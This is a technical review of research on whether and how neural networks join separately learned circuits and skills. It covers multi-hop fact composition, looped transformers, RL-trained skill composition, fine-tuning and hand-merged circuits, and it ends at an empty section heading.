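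A domino effect can also occur when tasks are independent. When one parity task was ten times rarer than another, it took only about twice as long to learn, and the network made rapid progress on it only after learning the common one. This happens because of the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Suppose the common task pushes a weight up with a gradient of 1 and the rare task pushes it down with a gradient of 0.1. An optimizer that uses only the sign of the total moves the weight up by a full step. Once the common task has no error left, the same optimizer takes full steps for the rare one. Under plain gradient descent, the two tasks' changes add up instead, so the rare task takes about ten times as long.

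Language models usually train with Adam, which partly resembles the sign-based rule because it divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients. Under Adam, a small but consistent gradient can still move a weight quickly, so a small remaining error doesn't guarantee that the weak link in the illustration grows slowly. The link would grow slowly if other n-grams, or random differences between batches, produced most of the gradient on the same weights. That is plausible for neurons that represent many n-grams in superposition, but it is an additional assumption.

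Liu and colleagues' mathematical account of the domino effect makes strong assumptions too. In its most detailed form, each skill corresponds to one direction in weight space, and the skills contribute separately to the loss. They add dependence between skills by hand, with a factor that holds one skill back until the others have formed. The account can therefore reproduce a dependence that researchers specify, but it doesn't derive one from gradients.

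### Learning long chains from short ones

In *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data*, Wang, Nichani and colleagues (2025) proved a related result for transformers. Their task alternates between facts in the text and facts the model has to memorise. For example, a text might state that John plays quarterback and that the football game is on Sunday. To work out when John plays, the model also has to know that a quarterback plays football. In the formal version, every fact belongs to a permutation, a one-to-one matching of N items, and answering a question of length k requires applying k memorised permutations and k from the text.

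If the training data contains only questions of length k, the data or computation required grows exponentially with k. This lower bound applies to statistical query methods, which learn only from approximate averages over the data. Researchers often use these methods as a stand-in for gradient descent. The result of a partial chain doesn't help such a method because it is uncorrelated with the final answer, much as with parity.

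Adding shorter questions removes the obstacle. If the data includes questions of length 1, 2, 4 and so on up to k, a transformer with log₂k + 1 layers can learn them all from an amount of data that grows only polynomially with k and N. The first layer learns single steps, the second joins two steps into a chain of length 2, and each later layer doubles the length by joining two chains from the layer before.

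The layers form in the right order even if the questions don't come in order of difficulty. In an idealised version of training on all lengths at once, the gradient on each later layer is zero until the layer before it has formed. Before then, the earlier layer spreads its attention evenly over all positions, and its output contains no information that the later layer could use.

The proof uses a much simplified transformer. Each layer has one attention head and no MLP, and Wang, Nichani and colleagues fix in advance what each head copies and where it writes the result. Training only has to learn where the heads attend, and each layer learns this in essentially one large step. The model also has a separate output for each question length. A more standard transformer, trained with Adam, showed the same pattern. It learned chains of length 4 when trained on a mixture of lengths 1, 2 and 4,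 but failed when trained only on length 4.

This comes closer to a second-order circuit than the staircase does. A chain of length 2 joins the results of two single-step lookups, which were already useful for answering single-step questions. But the same layer performs both lookups, at different positions in the text, and the attention that connects them forms in a new layer. This is more like connecting two uses of the same circuit than two circuits with different functions.

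### Does gradual joining contradict the quantization model?

The quantization model explains why a language model's overall loss falls smoothly as the model grows, even though some abilities appear suddenly. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023), knowledge consists of discrete units called quanta, such as a fact or a small algorithm. A network has either learned a quantum or not, and it learns the most useful ones first. The frequencies with which text requires them follow a power law, so the k-th most common quantum has a frequency proportional to k^(−(α+1)). If every missing quantum costs the same amount when it is needed, a model with the first n quanta has a remaining loss proportional to

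Σ_{k>n} k^(−(α+1)) ≈ n^(−α)/α

Each quantum lowers the loss in a jump, but the jumps add up to a smooth curve. Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of about 0.083 for the Pythia models. At that exponent, a model would need roughly 4,000 times as many quanta to halve its remaining loss.

Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on 500 parity tasks whose frequencies followed a power law. The network learned each task suddenly, but its average loss fell smoothly. On real text, the loss for a few tokens dropped at one model size, but for most it improved at several sizes. They interpret this as several quanta contributing to the same prediction. That interpretation is reasonable, but it makes their model hard to refute, because one can describe almost any gradual curve as a series of small jumps. The model is still used, for example in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026),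 which derives a scaling law from it for models that train repeatedly on the same data.

The original model treats quanta as independent for the purpose of calculating the loss. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, allow one quantum to build on others. They estimate that the time to learn a quantum is proportional to

conditional complexity / demand

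Demand is the share of examples that need the quantum, and conditional complexity is how hard the quantum is to learn given what the network can already do. Learning a part lowers the conditional complexity of any quantum that can use it.

In one experiment, each of 32 tasks combined the parity of some inputs of its own with a parity that all the tasks shared. The combination was NAND, which gives 0 if both parities are 1 and otherwise gives 1. A network that computes neither parity can do no better than predict 1 with a probability of three quarters, which leaves a loss of 0.81 bits. If it computes only the task's own parity, it can predict the answer with certainty when that parity is 0 but has to guess when it is 1, for an average loss of 0.5 bits. The loss on one task paused close to 0.5 bits, and fell again once the network had learned the shared parity. Computing one input to NAND lowers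 the loss even without the other, which isn't true of parity, so parts of this circuit could be useful before the whole circuit was complete.

Whether a network builds on its earlier parts also depends on the data. Minniti and colleagues trained networks on simple functions and on composite functions that contained them. When questions about the composites were 1.1 times as common as questions about the simple functions, the networks learned the simple functions first. When they were five times as common, the networks learned most of the composites first, apparently by a direct route. Second-order circuits may therefore be more likely when the training data often requires the parts on their own. But these experiments tracked only the losses on each function and didn't check whether the composite circuits used the simple ones.

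Quirke and colleagues claim that the German circuit complicates the quantization model, not that it refutes it, and that seems right. Quanta are units that lower the loss, so a link that leaves the loss unchanged isn't a quantum. If the link helps by reducing interference on other text, the study didn't track the relevant loss. The quantization model also allows a circuit that contains many quanta to form in more than one jump. The German neuron's influence on 189 trigrams could consist of many separate links, each formed abruptly at a different time.

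One could check this by plotting the dependence of each trigram separately, along with the weights from the German neuron to individual late neurons. Sudden steps at scattered times would fit the quantization model. If single links also grew gradually, the idea of discrete learning would need an exception for connections between parts that already work. Even then, the distinction between sudden and gradual growth would partly be a matter of degree. In Nam and colleagues' formula, a skill that starts from a product of 0.0001 takes 1.6 times as long to reach 90 percent as to reach 10 percent. For a skill that starts from 0.05, the ratio is almost seven, so its growth looks much more gradual even though the equation is the same.

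## Do facts and skills learned separately fit together afterwards?

Facts and skills learned separately often don't fit together unless training also includes cases that combine them. An ordinary transformer that learns two facts separately usually can't chain them in a single pass, even if it recalls each one perfectly. Models do better with skills they can apply in writing, because they can read each result before working on the next. Researchers teach the parts separately in these experiments, so they know the parts came first. But most experiments measure only answers, and a right answer doesn't show that one circuit feeds another.

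### Two facts in a single pass

"What is the birthplace of the singer of 'Imagine'?" is a two-hop question. One fact links the song to John Lennon, and another links Lennon to Liverpool. Researchers call Lennon, whom the question doesn't name, the bridge entity. A model that reasons in writing can write his name and then read it back. Without written reasoning, it has to identify Lennon in its earlier layers and use that result in later ones before it writes anything. Both facts are stored in the model's weights, whereas in two-hop induction the model can fetch them from the text.

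In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained an eight-layer transformer on an invented world of 2,000 entities, with 20 facts about each. The model saw 5 percent of these 40,000 facts only as single facts. The researchers combined pairs of the other facts into two-hop facts, using 273,600 of these for training and holding back others for testing. The model fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps, and until then it never got more than 9.2 percent of the held-back two-hop facts right. It approached perfect accuracy on them only after about 50 times as many steps, a delay known as grokking. On two-hop facts made from the 5 percent, its accuracy was still zero after two million steps.

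A plausible explanation for the delay is that weight decay favours the more compact solution. A model that memorises every training example has to store 313,600 facts, while a model that chains facts has to store at most two copies of each single fact, or 80,000 in total. The model learned to chain facts sooner with stronger weight decay, and also with a higher share of two-hop facts in the training data. With 18 two-hop facts for every single fact, it reached 96.7 percent on new combinations before it had finished fitting the training data.

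Wang and colleagues found the circuit using the logit lens, which applies the unembedding matrix to the residual stream partway through the network to show which token scores highest at that point. They also swapped internal states between runs to see which swaps changed the answer. In the trained model, the layers up to the fifth look up the bridge entity, and the remaining layers use it to look up the answer.

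The bridge entity could already be read at layer 5 when the model had only just fitted its training data, but swapping the state there had little effect on the answer. The effect grew during the long training that followed. So the lookup of the bridge existed early, and it was useful on its own for answering questions about single facts. The lookup of the answer seems to have formed later, from new copies of facts that the model already had in lower layers. On this evidence, the circuit is a new part built on an old one rather than a second-order circuit.

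The model needs the copies because a transformer can't send a signal back to an earlier layer. By the time the model has found the bridge entity, the layers that hold the original fact have already run. For the same reason, training can join two working circuits only if the first finishes before the second needs its output. The German neuron met this condition because the n-gram completions came in later layers.

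It also explains the complete failure on the remaining 5 percent. No training example used those facts as the second step, so nothing in training favored copying them into the upper layers.

Wang and colleagues' comparison task supports this explanation. Determining which of two people is younger requires two facts, but each can be looked up independently. The trained model looked up both ages in its lower layers, at different positions, and compared them in higher layers. This method needs only one copy of each fact, and the model succeeded even with facts that had never appeared in a comparison during training.

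A change to the architecture gives more direct support. When the first four layers and the last four shared weights, every fact in the lower half was also available in the upper half. The model then learned to combine facts that had only appeared alone in training, although this took much longer than learning new combinations of the other facts.

### Running the same layers twice

A looped transformer runs the text through all its layers several times. In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) trained a four-layer looped model on the same kind of invented world. With one pass through the layers, the model never combined facts it had seen only separately. With two passes it learned to do so after about 7,000 rounds through the training data, and with four passes after about 2,000. An ordinary eight-layer model, which does as much computation as two passes through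 four layers, could find the bridge entity for such facts but never the answer.

The looped model learned in three stages. It first memorised the training examples, then handled new combinations of facts that had appeared in two-hop examples, and finally combined facts that had not appeared in any. With extra passes after training, other looped models answered questions with more steps than any in their training data, though too many passes made the answers worse.

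Looping doesn't guarantee that the two lookups will fit together, as Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) found in *DiscoLoop*. They invented two worlds with 500 entities and 5,000 facts each. The model learned all 10,000 facts but was trained on two-hop questions about only one of the worlds. A model with two passes correctly answered 71.1 percent of new two-hop questions about that world and 8.3 percent of those about the other.

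After one pass, the model could answer every single-fact question, and on two-hop questions the logit lens gave the correct bridge entity a probability of almost 1 in both worlds. But the vector that represented the bridge entity was quite different from its embedding, the vector the model uses when the name appears in the text. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was 0.33 in the world with two-hop training and 0.27 in the other.

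This can happen because reading out a name only requires its score to be higher than those of the other names. Using the vector as an input is more demanding, since everything else in it can disturb the next lookup. To test whether this was the problem, Fu and colleagues mixed in the embedding of the most likely bridge entity between the two passes, without any further training:

new vector = (1 − α) × old vector + α × embedding

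The table shows how this affected the world without two-hop training. The similarities for the mixtures are calculated by assuming that both vectors have the same length.

| α | Similarity to the embedding | Correct two-hop answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.27 | 8.3 percent |
| 0.1 | 0.36 | 25.9 percent |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | Nearly 100 percent |

This is the clearest evidence so far that two working lookups can fail to connect because the first produces its output in a form the second can't use. The addition model didn't have this problem because numbers reached the adder in nearly the same form with or without variables. Here the model would have needed training on two-hop questions about the second world to make the forms match. Fu and colleagues also built the correction into the architecture, and the modified models learned to answer nearly perfectly in far fewer training steps.

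A looped model joins two uses of the same layers rather than two separate circuits. But the same mismatch could also prevent separate circuits in an ordinary transformer from working together.

### Facts taught in separate documents

The models in these experiments were small and trained only on invented facts. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) tested larger models that had already been trained on ordinary text. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on facts about fictional couples, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. For 450 couples, the training data also included two-hop questions, such as where Russ's spouse was born, answered with and without written reasoning. For another 243 couples, it included only the separate facts.

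On those 243 couples, all four models did well at single-fact questions and at two-hop questions with written reasoning. Without written reasoning, they did no better than chance on the two-hop questions. In Llama and Qwen, the loss on the right answers was about the same as on randomly shuffled answers, so there was no sign of partial success.

Balesni and colleagues then tried to store the facts in the right order by training layers 0 to 12 of Llama on the marriages and layers 12 to 24 on the birthplaces, but accuracy on two-hop questions stayed close to chance. If the facts had been stored in random layers, about half the pairs would already have been in a usable order, so the order of storage can't be the whole problem. Training in stages also made the model worse at single facts, so the test wasn't perfectly clean. In another experiment, they rewarded the model for representing the bridge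 entity in a middle layer, which it learned to do for the training questions but not for new ones.

The data may also have given the models too little reason to chain facts. Each couple with two-hop training contributed one two-hop fact and two single facts, a ratio of two-hop to single facts of 0.5. Wang and colleagues used a ratio of 7.2 and still had to train for a very long time. Balesni and colleagues acknowledge the difference and add that nobody knows the ratio in ordinary text.

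Llama answered some two-hop questions when both facts about a couple were always in the same training document. That isn't strong evidence of composition, because a document that mentions Russ and then Showing lets the model associate them directly, without using Hay.

Mixing new facts with old ones gives better evidence. Balesni and colleagues taught Llama, for example, that a fictional person's favourite programming language was Scala, then asked who created that person's favourite language, so the model had to use what it had already learned about Scala. Across 17 sets of such facts, it answered about 20 percent of two-hop questions correctly without written reasoning. It could give the real-world fact about 65 percent of the time, so it chained the facts in roughly three out of ten cases where it could have. Direct association can't explain this, because the people were fictional and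 the fine-tuning never mentioned the answers.

Oddly, a model can connect a new fact to an old one but not to another new one. Balesni and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning on single facts teaches a model to produce a bridge entity as an output but not to use the same representation as an input. Fu and colleagues' results fit this well. A real entity such as Scala appears in a lot of text, so the model may already have learned to look up facts about it from several kinds of internal signal. If so, a new circuit that produces one of those signals can connect to the old lookup without training on the combination. Nobody has traced the circuit in these models to check this.

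In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) taught GPT-2 models everything from the start, which removed the difference between early and late training. The models trained on short biographies of 100,000 fictional people, each with a friend and an enemy. For some of these people, the text also combined facts, for example by giving the birthday of someone's friend. The researchers tried eight versions of this extra text, and a ninth that only restated single facts.

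With the best version, the smallest model correctly answered 76 percent of new two-hop questions about people from the combined text after further training on questions. For everyone else, accuracy was 1 or 2 percent with every version. Some versions also made the model forget single facts about those other people, which alone would lower two-hop accuracy. But forgetting can't be the whole explanation. In a Llama-style model of similar size, one version with combined facts raised accuracy on new two-hop questions to 77 percent for the people it covered. The model could still recall 99 percent of the single facts about everyone else, but combined them correctly only 1 percent of the time.

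With extra text that named the bridge entity alone, accuracy on two-hop questions stayed at 2 percent. It reached 54 percent with ordinary sentences that left the name out and 71 percent with a more compact format. Learning to state the intermediate step is evidently different from learning to answer without stating it. Even the successful models got only about 1 percent of three-hop questions right.

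Karmim and colleagues conclude that a model must see entities in combinations during pretraining before it can combine facts about them. That seems too strong as a general rule. Looped models can combine facts without such exposure. Llama could also chain facts about fictional people it had never seen in combinations, but the bridge entities in that experiment were real. An ordinary transformer may need to have seen the bridge entity used as an intermediate result, regardless of which entity the question starts from.

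### Two-hop reasoning in large models

In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues tested models on real facts, leaving out questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in training text. The best models combined the facts about 80 percent of the time when the bridge entity was a country, but only about 5 percent of the time when it was a year. An example with a year is "Which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born?" The gap may arise because training text gives models far more practice at looking up facts from a country than from a year, but the accuracy figures can't confirm that.

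There is also some evidence from circuits. Balesni and colleagues cite a study that used attribution graphs to find a two-hop circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku, working alongside shortcuts that go directly from question to answer. The study shows that a large model can contain such a circuit, but not whether the circuit's parts once worked alone.

Models have become much better at working without written reasoning. *Think Fast* (Gould and Ward, 2026) tested frontier models on more than 30,000 questions from 43 benchmarks and estimated how long a person would need for tasks that a model gets right half the time. That time has doubled about once a year for six years, reaching just over three minutes for GPT-5.5. The paper's median forecast was more than 25 minutes by 2030, but early estimates for OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra are already around 30 minutes. In informal tests, GPT-6 Astra answered some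 questions that take four or five steps.

GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, and looping may well be part of the reason for its success. But it also differs from earlier models in other ways, and a long task doesn't necessarily require a long chain of sequential steps, because a model can do some of the work in parallel. Its success shows that a large model can combine facts internally, but not how training connected the circuits involved.

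### Chaining functions in writing

Skills are easier to chain if the model can write down the result of each one. It can then connect the skills through the text, by reading each result and applying the next skill to it, so good performance on composed problems isn't evidence of a second-order circuit, even if the model learned every skill separately.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, taught Llama 3.1 8B 25 functions that change a string of letters. One of them, func_16, removes repeated neighbouring letters, so it turns "aabc" into "abc". The model learned each function under a meaningless name, and later prompts didn't contain the definitions. The researchers then trained copies of the model in different ways and tested them on functions that had not appeared in any training composition:

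| Further training | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | Below 25 percent | Near zero |
| Rejection fine-tuning on pairs | 15 percent | At most 2.6 percent |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64 percent | 27 percent |

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a problem, and training makes the attempts that reach the right answer more likely. Rejection fine-tuning also starts from the model's own attempts, but it discards the wrong ones and trains the model to imitate the rest. Both methods trained on the same kind of two-function problems, so examples of composition alone were not enough. The comparison doesn't show which feature of reinforcement learning mattered. For example, reinforcement learning trains on failed attempts as well as successful ones, and it updates the model between attempts much more often.

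A model trained by reinforcement learning on single functions and pairs did better on problems with five functions than a copy without that training. Its advantage grew from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024. On easy problems, the copy caught up when it got many attempts. Critics argue that reinforcement learning only makes a model more likely to choose good answers it could already produce. If that were all, the copy should also have caught up on the five-function problems.

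Yuan and colleagues also had another model classify the errors on three-function problems. Before reinforcement learning on pairs, Llama ignored the composition in more than half of its answers, for example by applying only one function. Afterwards it never did so, and its most common error was getting a single function wrong. So the training seems to have taught a general procedure for working through the functions in order, without needing to build a new connection between the circuits for any two functions.

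The procedure also transferred to Countdown, a task in which the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target. A model that had learned the basics of Countdown scored about 17 percent on problems with three numbers. Reinforcement learning without any Countdown problems raised this to about 20 percent when it used single string functions, and to 35 percent when it also included pairs of them. A model that had learned to compose string functions but not the basics of Countdown failed completely.

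Later results are mixed. In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model learned to solve single problems in arithmetic over a finite set of numbers, then received reinforcement learning on chains of three to five such problems. It improved only if its earlier training had also included some chains of two. *Select and Improve* notes that this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result.

The length of the training problems might explain part of the difference. Suppose a model makes each connection between neighbouring steps correctly 10 percent of the time and makes no other errors. It solves a two-part problem in 10 percent of attempts, so its chance of at least one success in 16 attempts is about 81 percent. For a five-part problem, which has four connections, that chance is only about 0.16 percent, which leaves reinforcement learning with almost no successes to reward. Yuan and colleagues used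 16 attempts per problem and started with two-part problems. Their model had also learned from ordinary text and code, which presumably contain many nested functions.

Practice on compositions also mattered in other experiments. In *OMEGA* (2025), reinforcement learning on two mathematical skills separately often brought accuracy on each above 69 percent, but the models mostly failed problems that required both. In *Composition-RL* (2026), practice on two-part problems raised accuracy on three-part problems from 40 to 69 percent in a model with 4 billion parameters, and from 58 to 78 percent in one with 30 billion.

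It is hard to tell whether a composition is new without knowing what the model was trained on. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* avoids this problem with a small transformer trained only on rules for rewriting symbols. Reinforcement learning enabled the transformer to solve problems that the original model rarely solved even with many more attempts. Rejection fine-tuning helped early on but then stopped improving it.

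The structure of a composition matters as well as its length. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) represented each Countdown solution as a tree of smaller calculations. Models learned balanced trees, which split the work evenly, before deep and lopsided ones. They also reused smaller calculations in tree shapes they hadn't trained on. These findings describe written solutions, so they don't show what changed inside the models.

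### Combining examples in the prompt

A user can also prompt a model to combine skills without further training. In *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested 12 open models on nine combinations of simple tasks. In one combination, an asterisk before two words meant replacing each with its opposite, and a hash sign after them meant swapping their order, so "* Rich Humble #" should become "Proud Poor". The models could already find opposites and swap words, but they had to learn what the symbols meant from examples in the prompt.

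Each prompt contained examples of the simple tasks and usually some examples of the combination, in random order. More examples of the combination helped, but more examples of the simple tasks generally made the models worse at combining them. Llama-13B's accuracy fell by 7.5 percent on average as the number of examples of each simple task rose from 2 to 30.

When given more examples of the opposites task, the models more often made the mistake of giving the opposites without doing the swap. They seem to have treated the examples as alternatives rather than as steps to perform in sequence. Changing the symbols in the combined examples largely removed the effect of the simple examples, so the models were using the symbols to select relevant examples.

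Liu and colleagues also compared the outputs of the attention layers in Mistral-7B. These were about as similar between simple and combined questions as within each group. On another combination that the model handled well, the difference between the two groups was much clearer. This evidence comes from inside the model, but it is only a correlation, because the researchers didn't change the attention to see whether the answers would improve. They also didn't look for circuits for the two skills.

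Written reasoning didn't reliably solve the problem, because the models could match an example to the wrong step. The models did better when each simple example was rewritten as a combined one, with a special symbol marking the missing step. They already had the skills, and mainly lacked a way to tell which step each one belonged to.

### Does later training reconnect old circuits?

Neel Nanda has guessed that fine-tuning mostly strengthens, weakens and rewires circuits that a model already has, rather than building new ones. If he is right, fine-tuning could be a good place to look for second-order circuits, since researchers can check the original model to see which parts existed beforehand. Circuit studies so far partly support his guess.

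Prakash, Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, studied how Llama-7B tracks which object is in which box. They compared it with fine-tuned versions, including one trained on arithmetic that had become much better at this task. Mostly the same circuit performed the task in all the models. The researchers patched activations from one model into another and traced the improvement mainly to better handling of information about the position of the right object. The experiment shows that fine-tuning strengthened an existing circuit, but not that it joined two circuits that used to work separately.

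A study of backtracking comes closer. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares Llama 3.1 8B with a version that DeepSeek fine-tuned to reason in writing. The fine-tuned model sometimes backtracks, which means it stops, writes that its last step may be wrong, and tries something else. Ward and colleagues found a direction in the original model's activations that makes the fine-tuned model backtrack more when added to its residual stream. Adding the same direction to the original model doesn't cause backtracking.

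So the feature existed before fine-tuning, and afterwards something in the model responded to it in a new way. This is consistent with fine-tuning adding a new link from an old part. But the feature is a direction, not a circuit, and nobody knows whether it did anything useful in the original model. The components that respond to it could also have developed during fine-tuning, which would make this another case of a new part built on an old one.

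*Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) examined circuits for mathematical tasks that models could do well only after fine-tuning. The circuits' components stayed largely the same, but the connections between them (edges) changed considerably, as would be expected if fine-tuning rewired existing components. However, repeated searches can find different edges even in an unchanged model, so a fair test has to compare the change with that variation. It also has to show that the components performed the same functions before and after fine-tuning, because an attention head can stay in a circuit and do something new.

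Yuan and colleagues' string functions would suit such a test because the model learns every function before it practises any pairs. After this first stage, researchers could locate each function's circuit, train the model to give composed answers without written reasoning, and then patch the edges between the circuits. All three conditions for a second-order circuit would hold if the model succeeded, the original circuits remained intact, and cutting the new edges brought back the old failures.

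## Can circuits found separately be combined by hand?

Researchers can merge circuits that they found one task at a time, and if they merge them carefully, each circuit keeps most of its accuracy. But none of the merged circuits starts to use another's output. The circuits also come from a single trained network, so merging them successfully isn't evidence that they formed independently. Skills trained separately did form independently, but they mostly failed when researchers combined them in a single run of a model.

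### Two tasks, mostly the same heads

Circuits for different tasks can have many parts in common. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* compared GPT-2 medium's circuit for the Mary and John task with its circuit for answering questions about coloured objects. A typical prompt for the second task lists a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, then asks what colour the pencil is. The researchers traced both circuits with path patching and kept the most important 2 percent of heads for each task. The two circuits shared 25 of the 32 heads that appeared in either one, an overlap of 78 percent.

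Both circuits start by detecting a repeated word and end in mover heads, but the heads in between differ. The names task relies on inhibition heads, which steer the movers' attention away from certain words. In the colour task, other heads pass the movers information about which object the question refers to.

GPT-2 medium always answered with one of the three listed colours, but it was right only 49.6 percent of the time. Its inhibition heads were active but spread their attention over all the colours. The researchers forced three of these heads, and a fourth head that lowers the probability of whatever it attends to, to attend to the two wrong colours. This raised accuracy to 93.7 percent. Changing only the three inhibition heads raised it to 81.5 percent.

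The model couldn't make this repair by itself, because the researchers used the right answer to decide where the heads should attend. The more informative result is that the mover heads then paid less attention to the wrong colours, as expected from the names task. So the link from inhibition heads to movers also works on a very different kind of text. The researchers suspect that the model doesn't use this link on the colour task because the signal from the heads that identify the object may not be ready in time. Those heads are mostly in layers 11 and 12, and the inhibition heads are in layers 12 and 13.

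A large overlap isn't much evidence by itself. Li and Subramani measured overlap in the same way, as the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in either. The average was 0.56 between circuits for two different tasks, but 0.23 between circuits that two search methods found for the same task. A component may appear in two circuits because every task needs it. In the Llama model that Li and Subramani examined most closely, 14 of the 17 components common to all six tasks were MLP blocks. The objection is weaker for the GPT-2 result, which counted only attention heads and also tested what they did.

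### One addition feature, many uses

Smaller parts can also serve many purposes. In 2025, Anthropic researchers writing in the online journal Transformer Circuits Thread described a feature that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses for addition. The feature is active when the model adds a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, as in 36 + 59, and it helps produce an answer ending in 5. It is also active in a table of astronomical observations, where a period starts at minute 6 and earlier periods lasted about 39 minutes.

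The feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 also affects the model's answer in text that doesn't look like arithmetic, such as a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 is from 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers that both end in 9, the model predicted 1998 instead.

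The model can also use a sum as an intermediate result. In the attribution graph for "(4 + 5) * 3", the features for 4 + 5 push the model towards answering 9 and also feed later features that lead to 27. Like the German neuron, they have both a direct and an indirect effect. Addition was probably useful before the model could solve two-step problems, but confirming this would require checkpoints from Claude's training.

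*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports similar reuse in Llama 3.1 8B. When asked which month is six months after August, the model adds six and eight with its ordinary addition features, then converts the sum, 14, to February. Little else in text requires turning 14 into February, so the conversion may well be a new part built on an older adder.

### Merging circuits for string edits

Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024), in *Circuit Compositions*, combined circuits deliberately. They trained a transformer with 58 million parameters to edit strings using ten operations and combinations of them. Each prompt names the operation. Given "a b c d", for example, five of the operations produce:

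- reverse: d c b a
- swap: d b c a
- shift: b c d a
- echo: a b c d d
- repeat: a b c d a b c d

Their circuits are masks with one entry for each output activation of the attention and feed-forward (MLP) modules. A 1 keeps the activation and a 0 replaces it with its average for that operation. Gradient descent can't adjust a mask that contains only zeros and ones, so during the search each entry is

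mᵢ = σ(βsᵢ)

where sᵢ is a learned number and σ is a smooth function that rises from 0 to 1. Increasing β pushes every entry towards 0 or 1. The search minimises the difference between the circuit's predictions and the full model's, plus a penalty for the size of the mask. The model's weights stay fixed.

Most pairs of circuits had an overlap between 0.20 and 0.30. To judge that figure, it helps to know what chance would give. Two random masks that keep shares p and q of the activations have an expected overlap of about

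pq / (p + q − pq)

The copy circuit keeps about 13 percent of activations and the repeat circuit about 20 percent, so chance alone would give an overlap of 0.09. For two circuits the size of the largest, which keeps 39 percent, chance would give 0.24. An overlap of 0.25 is therefore meaningful for small circuits but not for the largest. The circuits for reverse, swap and shift overlapped more, at 0.36 to 0.42, yet they did worse than most circuits on other tasks.

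To combine two circuits, Mondorf and colleagues took the union of their masks, which keeps every activation that either circuit keeps. The remaining activations get their average values from the first circuit's task. Some results were surprising:

| Circuits merged | Task | First alone | Second alone | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat and reverse | Echo | 6 percent | 0 percent | 78 percent |
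| Repeat and reverse | Copy | 90 percent | 0 percent | 80 percent |
| Swap and reverse | Shift | 7 percent | 0 percent | 33 percent |
| Swap and reverse | Reverse | 27 percent | 96 percent | 45 percent |
| Swap and repeat | Repeat | 0 percent | 86 percent | 0 percent |

The union of the repeat and reverse circuits could echo a string, which neither circuit could do reliably alone. But this isn't the kind of composition a second-order circuit requires, where one circuit uses the other's output. If it were, the union should repeat and reverse the string instead of echoing it. In either order, that would turn "a b c d" into "d c b a d c b a".

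The full model could already echo with 99.9 percent accuracy, so this isn't a new ability for the network either. The prompt also still contained the word "echo". A union keeps more of the model than either circuit does, so it may restore enough of the original echo circuit. One could test this by adding randomly chosen activations to the repeat circuit, as many as the reverse circuit adds, and checking whether it still fails to echo.

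The union of the repeat and swap circuits can't repeat a string at all, even though it includes all the activations of the repeat circuit. Evidently, the other activations that a union restores can disrupt what a circuit does, even when all of the circuit's own activations are kept.

### Merging 39 speech circuits

In *CircuitTree*, Wei, Dunbar and Penn (2026) looked for a way to merge many circuits without such losses. They extracted 39 circuits from HuBERT, a transformer that processes speech. Each circuit detects one of 15 English vowels or 24 English consonants in recordings of short syllables. The circuits are masks over the model's weights and the connections between its components.

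Taking plain unions of the circuits made the detectors much less accurate, for two reasons. Some circuits keep only 2 or 3 percent of the weights while others keep 15 to 20 percent, so a union behaves mostly like the denser circuit. A weight that one circuit needs can also harm another circuit.

To correct for density, the method scales each circuit according to how full its mask is. If dᵢ is the share of a matrix that circuit i keeps, its scale factor is

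σᵢ = t / dᵢ

where t is the geometric mean of the circuits' shares, and the method limits the factor to between 0.05 and 5. For shares of 2 and 18 percent, t is 6 percent, so the sparse circuit gets a factor of 3 and the dense one a factor of one third.

To limit interference, a greedy algorithm goes through the 193 matrices of masks in order from input to output. At each matrix, it tries giving both circuits the union of their masks. It keeps the union only if each detector's F1 score stays within 0.02 of its original value. Otherwise, each circuit keeps its own mask.

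With many circuits, the order of merging matters. Adding them one at a time means testing a larger group each time, and if the newest circuit causes a failure, the others can lose sharing that worked. Wei and colleagues instead merge circuits in pairs, then merge the pairs into fours, and so on. This tree records which matrices the circuits could share at each level. If a merger fails near the top, the circuits still share within the largest group where sharing worked. For 16 circuits, this takes 64 tests per matrix instead of 135. It also preserves more accuracy. When choosing among the 15 vowels, the separate circuits were right 82.3 percent of the time, circuits merged in a tree 81.8 percent, and circuits merged one at a time 77.9 percent.

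Wei and colleagues then used the merged circuits to transcribe whole syllables. The consonant and vowel modules identify the two sounds, another circuit that was extracted separately determines which comes first, and a fixed template puts them in order. This system transcribed 64.8 percent of syllables correctly, compared with 66.0 percent when the 39 circuits ran separately.

### Does the merged circuit do anything new?

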